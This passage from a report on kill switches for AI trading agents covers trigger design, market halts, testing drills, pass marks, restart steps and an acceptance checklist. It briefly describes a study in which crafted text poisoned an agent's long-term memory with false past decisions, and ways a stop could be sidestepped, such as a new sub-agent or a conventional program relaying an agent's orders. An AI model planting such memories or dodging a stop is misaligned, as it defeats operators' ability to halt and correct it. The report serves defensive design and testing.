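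The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* adds two aims directly relevant to stops: to examine how behaviour amplifies stress and to explore interventions that change it. The planned results are a working prototype and a written report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and Business Quarter described it as still under way in late November. BIS has not published any findings. The findings will be more useful for understanding forced sales than market makers withdrawing within seconds, because the simulated agents are portfolio managers.

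The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). The term can also mean a control inside one firm, so his call does not turn Breeden's question about the whole market into policy.

### Varying the triggers

When setting kill-switch triggers, firms could avoid common defaults and round numbers, or choose each trigger at random within a range. Either approach takes little effort and makes it less likely that hundreds of agents will stop on the same tick.

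Varying the triggers works much less well in a large fall. Suppose the same ten firms have triggers $2 apart, from $97 down to $79. If the news alone takes the price to $91, four firms' triggers fire at once and their sales lower the price to $87. That sets off two more firms and then a seventh, and the price settles at $84. With all ten triggers at $97, it would have reached $81, so varying them reduces the $19 fall by only $3.

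Firms also have little reason to accept a late trigger. In the first example, the earliest seller gets about $97 and the last gets about $88, so each firm would prefer a higher trigger than everyone else's. A regulator could assign the triggers, but it would then hold a list of future forced sales that other traders could exploit if they saw it. Random triggers are harder to exploit, though the firm's risk officer has to plan for the worst trigger in the range.

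### Holding or hedging before selling

A firm can break the loop more directly by stopping its agent without immediately selling its positions. If the ten firms had blocked their agents at $97 and kept the shares, the stops would not have lowered the price. When only one firm is in trouble, whether to sell immediately depends mainly on the cost of closing its positions. When many are, waiting also avoids adding to the other firms' losses.

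But a firm can only wait if it has enough capital. One that trades with borrowed money may face a margin call within hours, and a crypto exchange will liquidate its positions automatically. Waiting can also turn a moderate loss into a failure that hurts the firm's creditors. A kill switch can't make up for missing capital, so the firms best able to wait are those that borrowed little beforehand.

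Hedging first has a different weakness, because the hedge is also a trade. In 2010 the fund group kept its shares and sold futures, and the selling spread from the futures market back to shares. If a thousand firms stop their agents and hedge with the same index future, they may all sell that future at once. A firm can reduce this risk by hedging only the part of a position that is too risky to hold unhedged, and by limiting the price it will accept.

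### Slowing agents down before stopping them

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The first response to unusual activity would raise transaction costs or limit the number of requests, but only for the fastest agents or one part of the market. The last would pause all non-essential agent activity. Each halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

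The triggers would include volatility and sudden increases in the number of transactions between agents. They could activate before the price finished falling in an event like the one in 2010, when 27,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds. Unlike a full stop, a speed limit also leaves some buyers in the market.

Tomašev and colleagues designed this for a controlled environment separated from real financial systems, so it needs care in a live market. Market makers need to change their prices quickly. If a limit slows their cancellations, they risk trading at old prices and may withdraw before the limit applies, so cancellations should be exempt. Higher transaction costs discourage buyers as well as sellers, and might do most harm to agents that trade often for a small profit, such as market makers.

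Reduce-only mode is a sensible intermediate step for one faulty agent but a dangerous one for general use. If many firms switch their agents to it at the same loss limit, those agents can still sell shares they own but can buy only to close short positions. When a price shock affects everyone, a better intermediate step is to limit the speed of both buying and selling.

### Halting the whole market

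A halt by the venue or a public authority avoids some of these problems because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time. Except late in the day, US stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if it falls 13 per cent. They close for the day if it falls 20 per cent. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that even a short halt can help when buyers exist but have withdrawn.

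The main argument against such halts is that traders who expect to be locked in rush to sell before one begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a halt can raise volatility as the threshold approaches and make the market more likely to reach it.

China tried a two-step version in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a main share index fell 5 per cent and closure for the day after it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January, the index reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the pause, and less than half an hour after the market had opened. Regulators suspended the system that night, four days after it had started. The thresholds were unusually close together, and prices might have fallen that far anyway, but the episode is evidence against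 graded limits as well as halts, because traders can take the first step as a warning that the second is near.

AI agents could make the rush faster, because many of them can calculate the distance to a public threshold and act on it at once. Keeping the threshold secret would help, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend withholding details of a market's monitoring from the agents in it for this reason. But human traders and firms want to know when they may lose the ability to trade, and they could estimate the threshold from the price at which the first halt happened.

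Halting only AI agents would raise further problems. Someone would have to identify their orders, and Business Quarter reports that financial institutions still need ways to tell which system began a transaction and on whose authority. A firm could avoid the halt by having a conventional program send the orders an agent had chosen. If agents had become important market makers, halting only them would, like the private pauses in 2010, remove buyers while everyone else kept selling.

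An authority also could not quickly prove that faulty models were the cause, which is the condition in Breeden's question. The staff report on the flash crash took almost five months. A workable halt would have to respond to prices, volume or a lack of buyers, which anyone can measure at the time. Applying such a halt only to AI agents would then be hard to justify.

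## Testing the switch and restarting after it has been used

A firm can test its kill switch before it needs it. RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation for algorithmic trading firms, requires them to check before deployment that they can switch an algorithm off in stressed markets, and to do so in an environment separate from live trading. The safest order is to test each stopping point alone, then test the whole chain in simulation, and then run a small live drill. The PRA (2018) expects people who did not write the code to run the tests and to record how the test system differs from the live one.

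### Each stopping point alone

When several blocks work together, one can hide another's failure. If the gateway rejects an order, nobody learns whether the broker would have rejected it too. The tester therefore tries each block separately in the test environment, with the others turned off.

| Stopping point | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order gateway | Send a new order and a cancel request after the block | Rejects the order, passes the cancel request |
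| Broker's block | Send an order that bypasses the gateway | Broker rejects it |
| Cancellation | Cancel every type of order the agent uses, including partly filled ones | Every order has a final status |
| Credentials | Try a withdrawn key, and a browser session opened before the stop | Both fail |
| Agent's process | End it and wait | Nothing restarts it, and its scheduled jobs do not run |
| Automatic trigger | Feed it figures just below and just above the limit | Fires only above the limit |
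| Record of the stop | Restart the gateway and the control service | The block is still in place |

The FIA advises that limits on message rates should never reject a cancellation. A tester can check this by sending new orders until the gateway's limit applies, then trying to cancel them.

### The whole chain in simulation

The next stage connects the real agent, gateway, control service and operator's screen to a simulated broker and venue. The tester introduces a fault at a random moment and starts timing immediately, so that the result includes the time people take to detect the fault and decide to press the button. Citigroup took about ten minutes just to recognise its error.

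RTS 6 requires firms to test their kill functionality and other controls once a year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A new agent has no such history, so the firm can test at the highest rate its gateway accepts.

Some trading firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) ran tests that replayed historical periods of market stress. This works less well for an AI agent, because its model may recognise the event from its training data. Wang and Saxena showed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a false report posted by hackers from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. The model sold in 28 per cent of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" in the report with "the President", it sold in 96 per cent. Test scenarios for agents should therefore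 be new, or at least change the names, dates and prices of the real event.

### What published trading agents suggest testing

Wang and Saxena also reviewed the safety controls across published trading agents. They started with 127 papers and kept the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail. Two reviewers used a framework called FARSIGHT to give each design no, partial or full credit on four measures of robustness to market shocks and five of security. No design earned full credit for robustness, and 12 earned no credit for reacting quickly to a shock. A low rating means only that the paper does not describe the control.

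For the seven designs with released code, ratings based on the paper matched ratings based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases. The QuantAgent paper, for example, describes a stop-loss that is missing from the code. An AI model rated the code three times and gave the same rating each time in 56 of the 63 cases, so a few ratings may be wrong. The mismatch is still a good reason to test the software that will trade rather than rely on its documentation.

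TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. A drill should therefore trigger the stop just after the model starts working on a decision, to check whether the stop waits for the agent's next step.

The study compared different automatic stops in a simulated market. Each of the 400 agents held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, based on choices the researchers had measured in real models. The figures below are the average deepest price falls for agents that followed the Chinese model DeepSeek.

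| Automatic stop | After a fake headline | After a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no stop | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

When the loss limit sold each agent's shares instead of halting the agent, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. A drill should therefore check that reaching the limit stops the agent from trading and does not start a sale that nobody chose.

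The freeze also fired when nothing was wrong. With agents that followed Gemini, it fired 2.4 times in a calm hour, or 1.5 times with a looser threshold. Tests need to cover quiet periods as well as crises so that the firm can count false stops.

The simulation assumed that both controls always worked, so it measures the value of a working switch but does not measure how often real ones fail. It also included traders who bought whenever the price fell below a fixed value. Real buyers may stay away, which would make waiting riskier.

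### Faults to introduce on purpose

A switch that works on a normal day may fail under the conditions that make someone use it. The tester should add faults to the simulation, first one at a time and then in pairs, because one network failure can cause several at once.

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Cut the link to a broker while cancellations are on their way | The operator confirms or cancels the remaining orders by another route |
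| Silent venue | Accept cancel requests but send no replies | The screen shows "unknown", and the stop widens after 30 seconds |
| Unreachable control service | Shut it down before the fault begins | The gateway refuses new orders but passes cancellations |
| Unavailable operator | Ask the person on duty not to answer | The backup stops the agent, or the gateway blocks it by default |
| New sub-agent | Start one during the stop | The gateway rejects its first order because the parent is blocked |

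The last test needs many repeats, with the sub-agent starting at a slightly different moment each time, because a flaw may appear only when the sub-agent starts in the fraction of a second between the trigger and the block.

RTS 6 requires some of this. A firm's business continuity plan must cover the loss of systems, staff and outside suppliers, and the firm must test the plan every year. The firm must also periodically check that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

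RTS 6 requires a firm's plan for disruptive incidents to include alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, although its article on kill functionality covers only orders. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, so a drill should track the price during cleanup as well as the time taken to stop.

### A live drill with small positions

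A simulation cannot show whether the broker's real block works or whether the emergency telephone number is correct. The FCA found that firms tested algorithms with small, closely watched trades in the live market. A firm can also test its kill switch during those trades.

The carmaker trade works well as a test at one-hundredth of its size. The agent has bought 6 shares ($300), sold 2 units of the fund ($200) and placed an order for 4 more shares when someone triggers the stop. The team has to cancel the order, confirm that nothing else is live and notice that the hedge is $100 too small. It then follows the default exit by selling 2 shares to balance the trade before closing both halves.

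The account used for a drill should hold only as much money as the firm can afford to lose if the drill fails, and a second person should have a separate way to stop the agent. The firm needs to tell the broker and the compliance team about the drill, but it should not always tell the operator on duty. The agent should place only orders that the firm is willing to have filled, because placing orders just to cancel them can look like spoofing.

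Operators have to use the simulation to estimate what it costs to sell $5 million of shares and how a venue behaves when thousands of cancellations arrive, because a $500 live drill can't show either. For an agent that trades daily, a live drill every three months is reasonable, with another after any change of model, broker or gateway.

### Measures and pass marks

The firm should base the pass marks on the loss it is willing to accept. For the example agent, which trades $100,000 a second, a $10,000 loss limit allows a stop time of 5 seconds. A pass mark of 4 seconds leaves a margin for stops slower than any in the drills.

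In 4 seconds the agent can trade $400,000, which would cost $8,000 at 2 cents per dollar traded. Suppose the firm allows $2,000 of this for closing the position and $6,000 for price movements until then.

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median stop time | 3 seconds | The expected speed; a rise is an early warning |
| Worst stop time | 4 seconds | Limits unwanted trading to $400,000 |
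| Share of orders confirmed cancelled | All that did not fill first, within 30 seconds | An unanswered order may still trade |
| Remaining exposure | $400,000 | The most the agent can build up in 4 seconds |
| Cost of cleanup | $2,000, or 0.5% of the position | The allowance for closing it |
| Time to close or hedge | 80 minutes | The allowance for price movements |

The last row assumes a share with daily volatility of 2 per cent. After 80 minutes, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that its price has moved against the firm by more than 1.5 per cent, a loss of more than $6,000.

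The median stop time can hide a very slow stop. If 19 stops take 3 seconds and one takes a minute, the median is still 3 seconds, but the slow stop would cost $120,000. The share of orders cancelled can also be misleading. In the example with 120 orders, the venue confirmed 112 cancellations, or 93 per cent. The drill could still pass if the other eight orders had all filled first, but it would fail if three of them were still unanswered after 30 seconds.

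### How little 20 clean drills prove

A switch can pass every drill and still be unreliable. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate still plausible |
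|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 20 clean drills, the switch may still fail up to about 14 per cent of the time. One failure in the 20 raises that figure to 22 per cent. The worst stop time is also uncertain, because 20 drills have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the slowest 5 per cent of stops.

A firm can run 300 simulated stops overnight, but they test only the failures the simulation can reproduce. The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Repeating the same fault in the same market 300 times adds little, and earlier results may no longer apply after the model or gateway changes.

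This uncertainty is a strong reason to have a second block. If the gateway's block and the broker's block each failed 14 per cent of the time, independently, both would fail together about 2 per cent of the time. A shared cause, such as a network outage, would raise that figure.

### What is known about firms' own practice

The FCA's review covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Its staff read each firm's latest assessment of its own compliance with RTS 6, then requested data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many could stop an order at their own gateway. The quality of testing varied more. Some firms' simulations were too basic or covered too few market conditions, and some firms had no formal testing policy.

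Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation testing, and some poorly understood how the suppliers had developed the algorithms. The same problem is likely to arise with rented AI models. Some lists of algorithms also omitted the people approved to operate them, which would make it harder to know whom to call in an emergency.

The FCA checked whether firms had addressed every part of RTS 6, which includes kill functionality. It published only high-level observations that do not mention kill switches, so the findings don't show whether the firms' switches work.

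The most widely quoted figure for US banks is wrong. Wang and Saxena say that 72 per cent of banks lack kill switches or failure-reporting protocols, and the same figure is in the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The survey behind it, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), asked 230 banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, and let them choose only one of four answers, so it did not measure how many banks lack either safeguard.

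| Least prepared area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting of AI failures | 37.83% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Customer remediation | 15.65% |
| Adversarial attack preparedness | 12.17% |

The 72 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. About a third of respondents see stopping a faulty model as their bank's weakest point in an AI incident, but nobody was asked whether their bank had a kill switch. A bank may have one and still consider it a weak point, and a bank without one may be even worse at reporting. In a press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35 per cent as respondents whose protocols "aren't in place", which the question did not establish. The survey also concerned AI in banking generally, such as lending and fraud detection.

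### Restarting the agent

A restart can repeat the original fault, so the firm should complete these steps in order:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the agent's memory, prompts, model version and logs before anyone changes them.
2. **Find the cause.** Reproduce the fault in simulation, fix it and show that the fix works.
3. **Reconcile the records.** Match every order and position in the firm's logs with the venues' and brokers' records, which RTS 6 requires as soon as practicable anyway.
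4. **Replace credentials where needed.** Issue new keys if someone may have manipulated the agent or seen its keys.
5. **Clear old plans and memory.** Remove queued messages, scheduled jobs, pending approvals and unfinished plans.
6. **Get approval.** Someone other than the operator reviews the evidence and signs the restart.
7. **Return at reduced limits.** Raise them in stages, with a new approval for each.

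The second step is harder for an AI agent than for a conventional algorithm, because an agent can act differently on the same inputs. If a fault appears in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 replays will all look normal. The firm would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If it still cannot find the cause, it can remove the tool or strategy involved, or keep the agent off.

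New keys are unnecessary after a simple fault such as a stale price feed. But keys can leak in unexpected ways. Wang and Saxena found that one code release could pass a data service's key to the model in an error message, and another printed its key in the program's output. Before withdrawing an old key, the operator should confirm that all orders sent with it are closed, because the key may be needed to cancel them.

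Clearing the current conversation may leave the problem in the agent's long-term memory. Four of the seven code releases saved memory to disk and reused it without checking it. In TradingAgents, crafted text could plant a false past decision and a false lesson for later runs. Wang and Saxena recommend replaying the day with clean data to find corrupted signals, and quarantining doubtful memories until someone has checked them. The firm can then restore the memory from before the fault and add the confirmed orders and positions. The strategy record preserves the purpose of any hedge that is still open.

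Someone independent of the strategy's profits, such as the risk officer, should approve the restart. If the broker, clearing firm or venue has also stopped the agent, each has to lift its own block, and the procedure may be unclear. Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)* says that a trading firm may release its own block, but a clearing firm has to contact the exchange's trade desk. Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* says that either can reset a switch that it activated through the web portal. A live drill should include lifting the block, so that the firm learns which procedure applies.

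RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the size and number of orders, and positions before it deploys an algorithm. The firm can start with limits low enough for a person to stop the agent in time. If the example agent places one $2,000 order every 10 seconds, a stop that takes 183 seconds allows $36,600 of trading and costs about $730. The FIA also recommends that a system refuse orders for any instrument without a size limit, which prevents trading from restarting with the limits missing.

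### Why the switch must never reset itself

Stopping an agent removes the signs of a fault without fixing it. Once the gateway blocks the agent, its order rate falls to zero and its position stops growing, so a switch that resets when these figures return to normal will soon let the agent trade again.

Suppose the example agent's switch takes 3 seconds to stop it and resets after ten minutes. The agent can trade $300,000 before each stop, and this cycle can repeat 39 times in a trading day of six and a half hours. That adds up to $11.7 million of unwanted trading and a loss of $234,000, even though every stop meets the 4-second pass mark.

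A false alarm at night could leave the agent off until morning, with a hedge unfinished. A separate pause that ends by itself can deal with brief problems, such as a gap in the data. Wang and Saxena's simulation used a ten-minute freeze of this kind, which suited a market shock that soon passed. The firm should limit how often a pause can end by itself, for instance by making the third pause in a day a full stop. If a hedge can't wait until morning, someone has to be on call overnight.

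A reset can also happen by accident, so the gateway should store the stop where it survives a power failure, and should start with the agent blocked if it can't read that record. A venue's block is not a substitute for this stored stop because it may end automatically, as Cboe's does.

### Acceptance checklist

An agent should not trade real money until the firm has evidence for every row.

| Area | Requirement | Evidence |
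|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One person on duty can stop the agent alone at any hour | Unannounced night drill |
| Trigger | Automatic stops work without the model | Test with the model disconnected |
| Trigger | The stop covers every broker, login, wallet and sub-agent | Orders sent by each route fail |
| Trigger | The agent cannot lift the stop or change its limits | Attempts with the agent's login fail |
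| Visibility | The screen separates a commanded stop from a confirmed one | It shows "unknown" in the silent-venue test |
| Visibility | Every order has a final status from outside the agent | Gateway, venue and broker records match |
| Visibility | Operators can see what each position is for | They can read the strategy record with the agent off |
| Speed | The worst stop time is within the loss limit | Results at twice the peak volume |
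| Speed | The gateway limits order size, order rate and total value traded | It rejects test orders above each limit |
| Speed | New orders stop if the control service fails | Test with the service shut down |
| Cleanup | Every strategy has a default exit and a named decision-maker | Approved record before the first order |
| Cleanup | Protective orders remain when the agent stops | They are still live after its process ends |
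| Cleanup | The exit works without the agent and within its cost limit | Small live exit and large simulated one |
| Cleanup | Only an authorised person other than the operator can approve a restart | The block survives a reboot and a new trading day |
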